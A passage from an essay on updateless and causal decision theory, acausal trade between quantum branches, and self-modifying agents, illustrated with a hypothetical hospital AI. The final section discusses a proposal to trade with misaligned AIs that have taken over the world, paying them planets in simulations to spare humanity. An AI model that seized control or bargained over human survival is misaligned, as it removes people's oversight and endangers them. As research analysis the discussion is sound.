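| Highest acceptable price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

If identity is physical, Sleeping Beauty doesn't care what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. Her expected gain at a price of £x is 1/2 − 3x/4, half that of someone who wants the highest total, so both will pay up to £2/3. If identity is psychological, she regards a lone Snow White as herself, since the two have identical minds. Her values then match those of someone who wants the highest average, and both will pay up to £1/2.

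Selfish agents who don't yet know who they are will act like agents who care about their copies. The definition of "selfish" determines whether they act as if they cared about total or average utility. Armstrong thinks the term is underspecified, because our intuitions about identity evolved in a world without duplication. He concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", since agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

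*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* points out that asking what one would have precommitted to doesn't help in this version, because no earlier agent exists to make a commitment. Armstrong relies instead on a principle that agents should make the same decision whenever their linked choices lead to the same payoffs. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle.

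A successor that hasn't yet looked at the coin is in a similar position, because the branches have separated but it doesn't know which one it is in. Even if it cares only about its own branch, a policy of paying is worth an expected $4,950 to it, because it might be the one that receives the $10,000. The selfish successor changes its mind about the policy only when it sees tails.

Armstrong's argument doesn't extend to what happens after that. He assumes that an agent can commit to a future decision, but makes an exception for a future self that has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies fall under the exception even if they are identical, much as two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" will disagree if they live in different countries. Armstrong also imagines a brand that compels anyone who wears it to cooperate with every other wearer.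 A causal decision theorist would see no reason to take the brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want all of them to have it. For the heads and tails successors, that ancestor is the agent on Sunday.

### When updateless agents leave themselves unchanged

If the Sunday agent gives its successors a fixed goal and an updateless way of deciding, the successors might later want to remove both. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove several results about when an updateless agent would not want to do this. Their agent has a prior p and a utility function u, and some of its actions are self-modifications that force it to respond to a later observation in a particular way.

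Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, such as a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, there is another policy that looks the same from outside. In that policy, the robot only pretends to use the iron, and later does voluntarily what the new wiring would have forced it to do. By fairness, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

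An agent can't realistically work out its response to every possible observation in one calculation. An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately when the observation comes, but still evaluates it by the original prior. Choosing separately can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is told which round it is in and expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it would gain by rewriting itself to choose the whole policy at once. To rule out such cases, the second theorem adds the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. Demski and colleagues find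 this unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response to some other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- A self-modification is worth as much as pretending to make it, given that the agent would respond in the required way anyway.
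- The agent knows that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule in future, though not which actions the rule will select.
- It expects the response it chooses separately to be part of the best combination of responses.
- When it relies on its future self to find the best response, it expects to do at least as well as if it had already identified that response.

Under these conditions, the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They admit that the last assumption is strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

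All three theorems use the same p and the same u throughout. If the agent's goal is "money for me and whoever I become", the Sunday agent and the tails successor maximise different functions, so the theorems don't apply. The theorems support premise 2 for an agent whose goal refers to all the descendants of Sunday noon, or one that adopted the weighted version of u′ on Sunday. Under the stated assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to change how it decides.

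An agent can keep the same prior and still use some evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging where the agent may lose $10 or gain $100, depending on the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Omega first lets the agent watch some trial tosses. If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to use them to estimate the bias, and to refuse only if the estimated chance of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the trial results.

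### Successors who made no commitment

If the agent did nothing on Sunday to bind its successors or fix their goal, the tails successor may see no reason to honour the old policy. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends this attitude using the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats the agent on Sunday and its successor on Monday as separate decision-makers. On this view, the Sunday agent should bind its successor if it can, but merely intending the successor to pay neither binds it nor obliges it to pay, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it.

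DiGiovanni discusses a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that she would be willing to set up a bomb that blows off her arm if she doesn't pay, and asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the traveller's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, meets them in the city, and the driver demands that the mother burn $5. He is frail and can't harm anyone. The mother is glad her daughter is alive, but burning the money now would do nothing to help. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in the city is in the same position with respect to her earlier self.

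In this example, the earlier and later selves still want the same things. A successor with an indexical goal has even less reason to comply. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay notes that an agent who sees tails may not care about the other branch at all. Schwarz similarly says in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that we can't expect an agent's separate choices to add up to the best plan if its preferences at different times aren't aligned, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

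The usual reply is that agents who update will lose money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) considers an example by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins about $15 if a coin lands heads and loses about $15 if it lands tails. After she goes to sleep, experimenters wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. Each time, they offer a bet that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails. Suppose Beauty updates in favour of tails because it involves more awakenings, and also takes into account that she will make the same choice at both tails awakenings. With a few cents added to each bet, she will accept them all. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she ends up about $5 poorer either way.

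DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, the loss results from two decisions made with different information, which doesn't show that the later decision was wrong. He applies the same reasoning to Omega's offer. An agent that can commit to paying should do so, but one "born into" the problem should refuse because, he argues, the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

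With a quantum coin, the tails successor can't refuse on the ground that the heads branch doesn't exist, because it does. It can still refuse on the ground that the people there don't matter to it, but that reason depends on its goal and isn't available to an agent that still cares about the heads branch. In a many-worlds universe, DiGiovanni's defence of updating therefore supports refusal only for agents whose concern has narrowed or who reject evidential decision theory (which he favours).

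His view that failure to commit excuses a bad outcome resembles one that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne put forward in 2004. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) states their view as the principle that counterintuitive results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. In one of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another. Each piece is worth eating whatever else she does, but if she eats infinitely many, she will have to leave Eden. She could avoid this by binding herself to take only a finite number. Meacham argues against the principle, partly because decision theorists had earlier used a similar excuse based on mixed acts (choosing at random between options), which he thinks fails for similar reasons.

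Meacham also points out that a causal decision theorist may bind itself too late. If a predictor acted before the agent was born, no commitment can affect the prediction. In the mugging, Omega examines the heads successor on Monday, so a commitment on Sunday will change what it finds. Even a causal decision theorist who cares only about its own future should therefore commit on Sunday. If Omega used a scan from Saturday, that agent would have no reason to commit.

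Agents who pay are $4,950 richer on average across the branches, but in the tails branch those who refuse are $100 richer. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that we can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing better.

### Which splits a commitment covers

In the comments on DiGiovanni's 2024 post, Wei Dai argues that agents who can modify themselves will often choose to become updateless and give up their indexical values. Most agents would then descend from agents that had done this, and Dai finds it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody does it. DiGiovanni replies that those agents had predecessors who bound them to being updateless, whereas he had no such predecessor.

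Wei Dai then asks why someone who becomes updateless should use the beliefs they have on that day. If DiGiovanni had known about these ideas at 15, he might have committed himself then, so perhaps he should now act as if he had. DiGiovanni isn't persuaded, because the 15-year-old who made the commitment is hypothetical. He thinks an agent should become updateless with respect to the beliefs it has when it makes the change.

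If DiGiovanni is right, the date of the commitment determines which siblings the agent will act for. If an AI that cares only about its own future fixes its goal and becomes updateless on Sunday, its tails successor will pay Omega on Monday. If the tails successor is the first to do this, on Tuesday, it will still refuse any deal that depends on Monday's coin but will keep deals that depend on later coins. Premise 2 can therefore hold for branches that separate after the commitment and fail for those that separated before it.

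## When acting for another branch pays

Suppose the hospital AI fixed its goal on Sunday and became updateless, so its successors still rank policies as it did then. They will act unusually only if the policy it ranked highest on Sunday has one branch give something up for another. According to premise 3, some such policies score higher than every policy without that sacrifice, but this is false in most everyday situations.

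### When each branch can be handled separately

Let a_H be what the successor does in the heads branch and u_H(a_H) how good things are there as a result, with a_T and u_T(a_T) for the tails branch. If nothing done in one branch makes any difference to the other, a policy is worth

V = w_H · u_H(a_H) + w_T · u_T(a_T)

The tails act appears only in the second term. Whatever the heads successor does, the best tails act is therefore the one with the highest u_T. The weight w_T doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies the value of every option in the tails branch by the same number. The same reasoning applies to the heads branch, so the best policy simply combines the best act in each:

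max V = w_H · max u_H(a_H) + w_T · max u_T(a_T)

With more branches the formula becomes V = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(aᵢ), and we can still maximise it one term at a time.

For example, suppose a storm cuts the hospital's power line in the heads branch, and the price of generator fuel doubles in the tails branch. The heads successor can repair the line (worth 8) or rely on the generators (worth 5). The tails successor can ration fuel (worth 6) or pay the new price (worth 4). On Sunday the AI favours repairing on heads and rationing on tails, whether the heads branch has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. On Monday evening, a tails successor that cares only about its own future rations fuel because 6 exceeds 4. An updateless successor that still cares about the heads branch does the same, since paying the higher price would make the tails branch worse and do nothing for the heads branch.

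In cases like this, caring about all one's descendants and being updateless make no difference to behaviour. The derivation assumes that what happens in a branch depends only on the acts performed there, that the successors' acts can vary independently, and that the total value is a weighted sum over branches. Greaves builds the last assumption into her formula by assigning consequences to single branches rather than to the multiverse. A sacrifice for another branch can be worthwhile only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

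### Predictors that respond to the whole policy

Omega's offer violates the assumption that only local acts matter, because what the heads successor receives depends on what the tails successor would do. The blog post *SUDT* (short for "simple updateless decision theory") allows for this by making the outcome in each possible world a function of the agent's entire policy, including its responses to situations that never arise in that world.

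To find out when paying is worthwhile, let w_c be the weight of the branch where the agent can pay a cost c, and w_b the weight of the branch where a predictor may give it a benefit B. Let q be the chance of the benefit if the agent's policy is to pay, and r the chance if its policy is to refuse. Then the two policies are worth

paying: w_b · q · B − w_c · c

refusing: w_b · r · B

and paying is better when

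w_b · (q − r) · B > w_c · c

Only the difference between q and r matters. If Omega gave the money to everyone, both would equal 1 and nobody would have a reason to pay. With equal weights, a benefit of $10,000 and a cost of $100, paying is better whenever q − r exceeds 0.01. If Omega is right 60% of the time, then q = 0.6 and r = 0.4, so paying is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,950, while refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $2,000.

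Newcomb's problem gives a condition of the same form. An agent can take only a closed box, or also take an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The same person pays the cost and receives the benefit, so the weights cancel and the condition is (q − r) · B > c. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning agent on a version with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one. If the predictor has accuracy α, then q = α and r = 1 − α, so leaving the dollar pays when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent learned to leave the dollar when the accuracy was above 0.55 and to take both boxes when it was below.

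*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers Newcomb's problem with the usual stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Taking only the closed box is worth $750,000, and taking both is worth $251,000. The paper suggests that such a predictor might work by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the closed box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent leaves the open one. The difference q − r is then the probability that it runs the simulation, which is a half. If Omega worked this way, paying would be worthwhile even if Omega simulated the agent only slightly more than one time in a hundred.

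The required sacrifice can be much larger than $100 if the other branch has enough weight. In an example from *SUDT*, Omega tells the agent that a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads. If the agent now says "heads", Omega will build a friendly AI, and if it says "tails", Omega will destroy the world. But Omega predicted the agent's answer before the toss. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have built the friendly AI if it had predicted "tails", and destroyed the world otherwise. With a quantum coin, a policy of saying "tails" leads to a good future in branches with a total weight of 0.999, compared with 0.001 for a policy of saying "heads". The best policy therefore requires the agent in the heads branch to let its own world be destroyed. *SUDT* accepts that an agent that cares only about its own branch should still say "heads".

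Some predictors might also reward refusal. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that an earlier quantum event leads to No-mega in branches with total weight p, and to Omega's coin toss in the rest. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

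Other commenters replied that an agent who has met Omega knows that Omega exists and has no evidence of No-mega. But an updateless agent ranks policies by the beliefs it had before it met anyone, so it can't dismiss No-mega on that ground. A more useful reply for this agent is that for every No-mega secretly watching, there might equally well be a being that secretly rewards people who pay. The two possibilities roughly cancel, so the agent can decide based on Omega's offer alone.

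A threshold of 0.01 is low, but the agent still needs some reason to expect payers to do better than refusers. The tails successor can never check whether the heads successor received the money, so its evidence about Omega has to come from its own branch and from the past the two branches share.

### Successors that want different things

Successors can also benefit each other without a predictor, if they reason alike and each can supply what the other values. *Acausal trade barriers* describes a game between two AIs that can't interact. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples. Each can cooperate by making ten of the item the other values, or defect by making one of the item it values.

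Armstrong doesn't apply the game to branches, but suppose that Monday's coin toss determines an AI's goal, so that its successor is Clippy in the heads branch and Stapley in the tails branch. Each branch has a weight of one half. If Clippy values paperclips in both branches, the outcomes are worth

both cooperate: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

both defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Stapley gets the same figures for staples. But if each AI counts only what happens in its own branch, cooperation is worth 0 to both, because neither makes any of the items it values. Defection is still worth 0.5, so they defect.

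Clippy would get the most, 5.5, if it defected while Stapley cooperated. Armstrong rules this out by assuming that the AIs are identical except for their locations and goals, and that they know this and take it into account when they decide. Clippy then can't treat Stapley's act as fixed when it considers changing its own.

A commenter objected that such perfect symmetry is unrealistic, since paperclips and staples require different resources. Armstrong replied that he had assumed symmetry because it allowed him to model the trade. (His aim was to prevent it, by subtracting from each AI's utility what it would have expected to get if it had never been switched on.)

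Cooperation doesn't need perfect symmetry, however. Let q be the chance that Stapley cooperates if Clippy does, and r the chance that Stapley cooperates if Clippy defects. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 10q to Clippy, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10r, so Clippy should cooperate if q − r exceeds 0.1. This is the same condition as for paying Omega, with ten gained and one given up. The branches don't need equal weights either. If the two AIs are certain to choose alike, both prefer cooperation as long as neither branch has more than ten times the weight of the other.

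Premise 3 concerns the AI's ranking on Sunday, before Clippy or Stapley exists. If the Sunday AI valued only paperclips and knew that its tails successor would value staples, it would compare 5 with 0.5, as Clippy does, and would want Clippy to cooperate. If it valued both items equally, cooperation would involve no sacrifice, because ten items are better than one within each branch.

### When one success is enough

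The sum over branches can be the wrong measure of what an agent wants. Suppose that on Sunday the AI learns that an asteroid is heading for Earth. Exactly one of two methods, X and Y, will deflect it. The two are equally likely to work, and the same one works in both branches. Each successor has time to try only one.

| Plan | Weighted sum of successes, on average | Chance that Earth survives in at least one branch |
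|---|---|---|
| Both successors try X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X in the heads branch, Y in the tails branch | 0.5 | 1 |

An AI that adds up successes by branch weight is indifferent between having its successors all try the same method and having them try different, equally promising ones. An AI that wants above all for life on Earth to survive in at least one branch will have its successors try different methods.

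So far neither branch has given anything up. But suppose X has a 60% chance of being the right method and Y a 40% chance. If both successors try X, Earth survives in both branches or in neither, and the chance of survival somewhere is 0.6. If the tails successor tries Y instead, the chance of survival somewhere rises to 1, but the chance of survival in its own branch falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The average weighted sum also falls, from 0.6 to 0.5.

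The tails successor will make this sacrifice if it expects the heads successor to try X, as they planned on Sunday, and still has the Sunday goal. Trying Y then does the most for that goal, even by the standards of causal decision theory, so the sacrifice doesn't require a predictor or successors that reason alike. The tails successor can also update on the coin, since it uses the result to decide which method to try. But if it has come to care only about its own branch, it will try X.

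Price would allow an agent such a preference over the whole spread of outcomes, but Wallace's axioms exclude it. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, traces the exclusion to a principle he calls Branch Independence. Under this principle, an agent comparing two acts should ignore any branch where they come out equally good. Mandolesi says that Wallace's axiom about consistency over time contains the principle, but that Wallace never discusses it.

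Mandolesi's example uses bets on measurements of an electron's spin, with equal weights for up and down. Bet A pays $1,000 if the spin is up and costs $100 if it is down. Bet B pays $1,000 if it is up and nothing if it is down. In bet C, the agent takes bet B, and its successor in the down branch then takes bet A on a new measurement. Under Branch Independence, someone who prefers bet A to not betting must also prefer C to B.

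Preferring bet C to bet B is sensible if we use the branch weights, since B is worth $500 and C is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.25 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $725. But B already guarantees that some successor gets $1,000, and C only adds another group of winners and a group of losers. Mandolesi argues that an agent could reasonably think the new winners join the existing ones without making them any more important. Denying this requires a measure of how much each group matters, which Wallace's proof was supposed to establish. This is a good objection to Wallace's claim that every rational agent must value branches separately, but it gives an agent that already uses the weighted sum no reason to abandon it.

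*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* applies similar reasoning to AI training. It proposes using quantum random numbers in training, so that an AI that turns out badly in some branches may turn out well in others. Existing generators cost about half a cent per request, which is little compared with the other costs of training a large model. The post answers the objection that quantum randomness already causes enough variation to produce both good and bad outcomes by arguing that computers are largely deterministic despite quantum mechanics.

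The objection also affects the asteroid case. If quantum noise already ensures that Earth survives in some branch of tiny weight, an AI that wants only one surviving branch gains nothing by dividing the work. It would have a reason to divide the work if it wanted Earth to survive in branches with a total weight of at least, say, a quarter. When both successors try X, the surviving weight is 1 or 0, and it reaches a quarter with probability 0.6. When they try different methods, the surviving weight is always 0.5. But using different methods also guarantees that Earth is destroyed in half the branches by weight, and an agent strongly averse to disaster might prefer that both successors try X.

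### Bets placed before the split

An agent that acts before its descendants separate can also make one better off at another's expense by ordinary causation. On Sunday, the hospital AI might sign a contract with a fuel supplier. If the coin lands tails, the hospital pays $100. If it lands heads, the supplier delivers $100 worth of fuel for free. Suppose the fuel is worth $300 to the hospital in the heads branch, where the storm has cut the power line. The contract is then worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100.

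Nothing passes between the branches here. The supplier also has two successors, one of whom receives the $100 while the other delivers the fuel. The contract was made on Sunday, so it exists in both branches, and a court in the tails branch can enforce it. The AI only needs to care about both descendants when it signs. Its successors don't have to be updateless or care about each other.

To a designer in the tails branch, the $100 payment looks just like paying Omega. To tell the cases apart, the designer has to find out whether the AI made an enforceable agreement before the split or is paying because of what it expects a predictor to do in another branch.

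### Cooperation for causal decision theorists

A causal decision theorist has no objection to signing such a contract, or to binding itself to a policy that it would otherwise abandon. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calculates the gain for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that takes both boxes even when it can see the million will rarely find it there, and can expect to win about $11,000. If the agent can bind itself beforehand to take only the million whenever it is there, it can expect $990,010.

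Even without a commitment, a causal decision theorist may have a reason to pay Omega if Omega makes its prediction by running a simulation. An agent that is asked for $100 might be the real successor in the tails branch or a simulation that Omega is running in the heads branch. If it can't tell which, and gives each a probability of one half, paying has a 50% chance of causing the heads successor to receive $10,000 and a 50% chance of costing a real $100. The expected gain is again $4,950. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* uses the same kind of uncertainty to show how a causal decision theorist could leave the open box in Newcomb's problem.

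The doubt about being simulated also affects an AI that cares only about money in "this branch", because if it is in the simulation, "this branch" is the heads branch. But the argument fails if Omega can predict the AI's choice by examining its program without running it, or if the AI can tell that it isn't being simulated.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that many-worlds quantum mechanics gives causal decision theorists a more general reason to cooperate. Most of the paper concerns cooperation with similar reasoners in distant parts of the universe, which a causal decision theorist would not commit to because it can't affect what they do. But it would commit to cooperating with its future copies, because its commitment helps cause their behaviour. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, near-copies of every agent constantly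 come into existence in large numbers. Oesterheld adds that an agent benefits, in purely causal terms, from committing its self tomorrow and its self in 30 years to cooperate with each other. He concludes that a weaker version of his argument seems to apply to causal decision theorists too.

The commitment is useful only if the copies can do something for one another. Oesterheld's argument shows that a causal decision theorist can arrange for its successors to cooperate, but not that they would gain from cooperating across branches. If all the successors want the same things, value them additively across branches and face no predictors, each will do best by looking after its own branch, which requires no commitment. Oesterheld similarly says of his wider proposal that if all the agents who reasoned alike also had the same values, they wouldn't need to cooperate, apart from some coordination.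 The gains he has in mind come from agents with different values, each of whom can sometimes do a great deal for the other's goals while giving up little of its own. Two successors are unlikely to differ that much on Monday evening, but they might after 30 years in separate branches.

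## Sibling branches whose agents have different values

Thirty years after Monday's toss, the hospital AI's two successors may have quite different values. One might have run a children's ward and the other a research laboratory, and engineers might have retrained each of them several times. Both still descend from a single AI that chose a policy on Sunday with both of them in mind. If they are updateless, each can work out what that policy requires of it and expect the other to do the same.

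But suppose no AI exists on Sunday. A company starts a training run on Monday, and a quantum random number determines how it turns out. In the heads branch it produces Clippy, which wants paperclips, and in the tails branch it produces Stapley, which wants staples. No earlier AI has ranked policies for the two of them. On Sunday there is only a civilisation of people who want many different things and have mostly never thought about how to rank such policies. Premise 2 therefore doesn't apply, because Clippy and Stapley can't keep to a standpoint that no agent held.

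### What links agents built after the split

Clippy and Stapley could still trade if each can predict the other. Clippy might work out which AIs the company could have built, simulate them, and help the ones that would help it in return. Clippy can't observe the tails branch, but it can study the company's records up to Monday, which are the same in both branches.

They might also coordinate without simulating each other if they reason alike, as in Armstrong's game, and two AIs from nearly the same training run may well do so. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses this kind of cooperation. He sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances. Let p(t′|t) be the probability that an agent of type t assigns to another similar reasoner being of type t′. In a large enough universe, an agent of type t gains from a compromise if

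Σ p(t′|t) · (what t gains when t′ compromises) > p(t|t) · (what t loses when t compromises)

where the sum runs over all the other types. An agent that is certain every similar reasoner shares its values has p(t|t) = 1, so it has nothing to gain.

Treutlein also shows how quickly the gains shrink as agents come to expect fewer partners with different values. Suppose there are two types, each agent has one unit of resources, and the benefit to either goal grows with the square root of what an agent spends on it. Each agent thinks that a proportion p of similar reasoners have the other goal. If everyone gives a share x to the other goal, the deal is worth

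(1 − p) · √(1 − x) + p · √x

to each type, compared with 1 − p if nobody gives anything. When p is 0.5, it is best to split resources equally, and everyone does 41% better than without a deal. When p is 0.1, the best deal has each agent give away about 1.2% of its resources, and the gain is only 0.6%. A low p hurts twice, because there are fewer partners and each of them gives less. (The gains fall more slowly if benefits grow with the logarithm of spending.)

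This is a problem for agents that rely on similarity, since those who reason alike often want the same things. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds) argues that the agents whose choices mirror ours either roughly share our values or have values we can hardly predict. Trade is pointless in the first case and risky in the second. A reader of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* doubts that distant agents are in similar enough situations for their decisions to be linked. Both objections are weaker for Clippy and Stapley, which came out of the same company in the same week, than for agents in distant galaxies, but they become stronger the longer ago the branches separated.

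### When one successor gives way to another

Trade requires both sides to gain, but a policy chosen before the split can also have one successor simply give way to the other.

Suppose the hospital AI has no final goal on Sunday. Its designers have told it to learn what the hospital's governors want, and Monday's toss decides which of two boards takes over. In the heads branch, its successor L learns to care only about its own hospital in its own branch. In the tails branch, its successor R learns to care about wild birds in every branch. The hospital in L's branch owns a spare field. A car park there would be worth 1 to L and nothing to R, while a meadow would be worth 2 to R and nothing to L.

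On Sunday the AI doesn't favour either set of values, so it gives each a weight of one half:

car park: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

meadow: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

The best policy is to keep the meadow. If L sticks to that policy, its hospital goes without a car park, and R can give it nothing in return because L values nothing in R's branch. No predictor is involved, and R doesn't have to do anything or even know about the meadow. L keeps the meadow because it still ranks policies by a total that includes R's values, much as an agent with the summed goal u′ includes positions it no longer occupies. L would build the car park if it judged by its own values alone.

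Writers on updateless agents call values like R's "nosy" and worry that they would override values concerned only with their own world. The problem is more obvious with ten possible boards, nine of which care only about their own branch. If each board has a weight of 0.1, a car park in any of those nine branches scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and a meadow scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the one board that cares about birds everywhere would decide what happens to all ten fields.

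One possible remedy is to give every set of values the same total amount of concern to distribute. With two branches, R would have to divide its concern between them, so the meadow in L's branch would be worth 1 to R instead of 2. The meadow's score would fall to 0.5, equal to the car park's. With ten branches it would fall to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the nine local boards would get their car parks. But the designers would have to add this as an extra rule, because caring about birds in one branch doesn't require caring less about birds in another.

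The example also assumes that the two boards differ in values rather than in factual beliefs. If R's board had instead discovered that birds suffer more than people thought, L's board would be making a factual mistake, because birds are the same in both branches. Once L's board learned this, it could keep the meadow on the basis of its own values.

### Whether L can refuse

The calculation treats 1 unit of L's values as equal to 1 unit of R's, but the agents' choices don't reveal a common scale for comparing their values. If we multiply all of R's values by a quarter, R will make the same decisions, but the meadow will score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the car park's score.

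Treutlein shows that cooperating agents can't avoid this problem. To reach an outcome where no agent could do better without making another worse off, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, so they need a way to choose the weights. One method is to rescale the functions so that they all vary by the same amount. Treutlein argues against relying on such methods, because they can leave an agent worse off than if it had made no deal.

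He prefers to model the agents as bargaining. The best-known solution, John Nash's, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Without an agreement, L builds its car park, which gives L 1 and R 0. If they turn a share x of the field into meadow, L gets 1 − x and R gets 2x. Any meadow leaves L worse off, so L keeps the whole field.

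L would agree to a meadow only if R had something to offer in return. Suppose L's board also cared about medical research wherever it takes place, and R could fund research worth 3 to L while losing 0.5 itself. Trading the meadow for the research would make L better off by 2 and R by 1.5. This is ordinary acausal trade, and it depends on L caring about something outside its own branch.

Bargaining is also difficult when the agents can't actually negotiate. Treutlein points out that it isn't clear what would happen without an agreement. Each agent might pursue its own goal, or it might plan to do harm to get better terms. L can threaten R this way because R cares about the birds in L's branch, but R can't harm anything L values. With more than two parties, some may also do better by leaving the general compromise and making a separate one.

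Whether L may insist on a bargain depends on how the designers built the Sunday AI. In a bargain, L and R are separate parties, each entitled to what it could get alone. If the Sunday AI adopted the weighted sum as its permanent goal, L is still pursuing that goal and has no separate interest to bargain for.

### Paying an AI in another branch to spare humanity

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a trade between people in some branches and AIs in others. Suppose that in some branches humans build a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs. It takes over the world and would by default turn Earth into paperclips. In other branches, humans build an AI that does what they want and use it to settle much of the reachable universe.

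The survivors then run a large number of simulations of societies that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI takes over but leaves the humans on Earth alone and modifies itself so that it will never harm them, the survivors give it ten real planets. An AI that has only just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation.

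Matolcsi regards this as basically the same as acausal trade, and most of the discussion under the post leaves out the simulations. The AI benefits if what the survivors give it is worth more to it than what it gives up, with both weighted by branch. If predictions are accurate, giving the AI ten planets for each one it gives up is enough as long as the survivors' branches have more than a tenth of the weight of the branches where the AI took over. If they have less, the survivors must offer more.

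A deal is possible because the two sides value planets differently. The AI wants as many paperclips as possible, so ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save the people on Earth. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, since ten planets could support far more happy people than one.

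Sparing humanity may require the AI to give up more than a planet, because it might have to build its first factories elsewhere and so start expanding later. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. Allowing for alien rivals, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources the AI could reach by at most one hundred-millionth, and thinks enough people would contribute to give the AI ten times that in return.

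As in any trade between branches, the AI has to want paperclips in other branches too, unless it thinks it might be in one of the simulations.

The humans also need a reason to keep their side of the bargain. Once Matolcsi and everyone he knows are safe, he might no longer see the point of giving up good planets for people in other branches. He therefore wants to commit now, which he describes as his current self "yelling at" his future self. Wei Dai asks why the future self should listen, since an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replies that the adult might well honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answers that this is a small sacrifice for rich people today, because they have little use for more money, but not for people who would value the last planet as much as the first.

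### How much the survivors could pay

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't think the survivors would need a commitment. He would pay the driver who rescued him from the desert because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying there. Similarly, he expects a competent civilisation to prefer a multiverse where lucky branches give up a little to save unlucky ones over a multiverse where they don't, because it doesn't treat any one branch as the real one when it considers counterfactuals.

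Soares therefore accepts that such payments make sense in principle, but he doubts that the survivors would have enough resources to make them. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he debates this with Ryan Greenblatt, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, and sums up Greenblatt's case in round numbers. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, and each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on saving those that don't, there is a billionth of a universe for each failure. If the AI also charges a thousand times the basic price, to cover its costs and match other offers, humans in a failed branch can still expect a trillionth of their universe, which would be tens of billions of stars.

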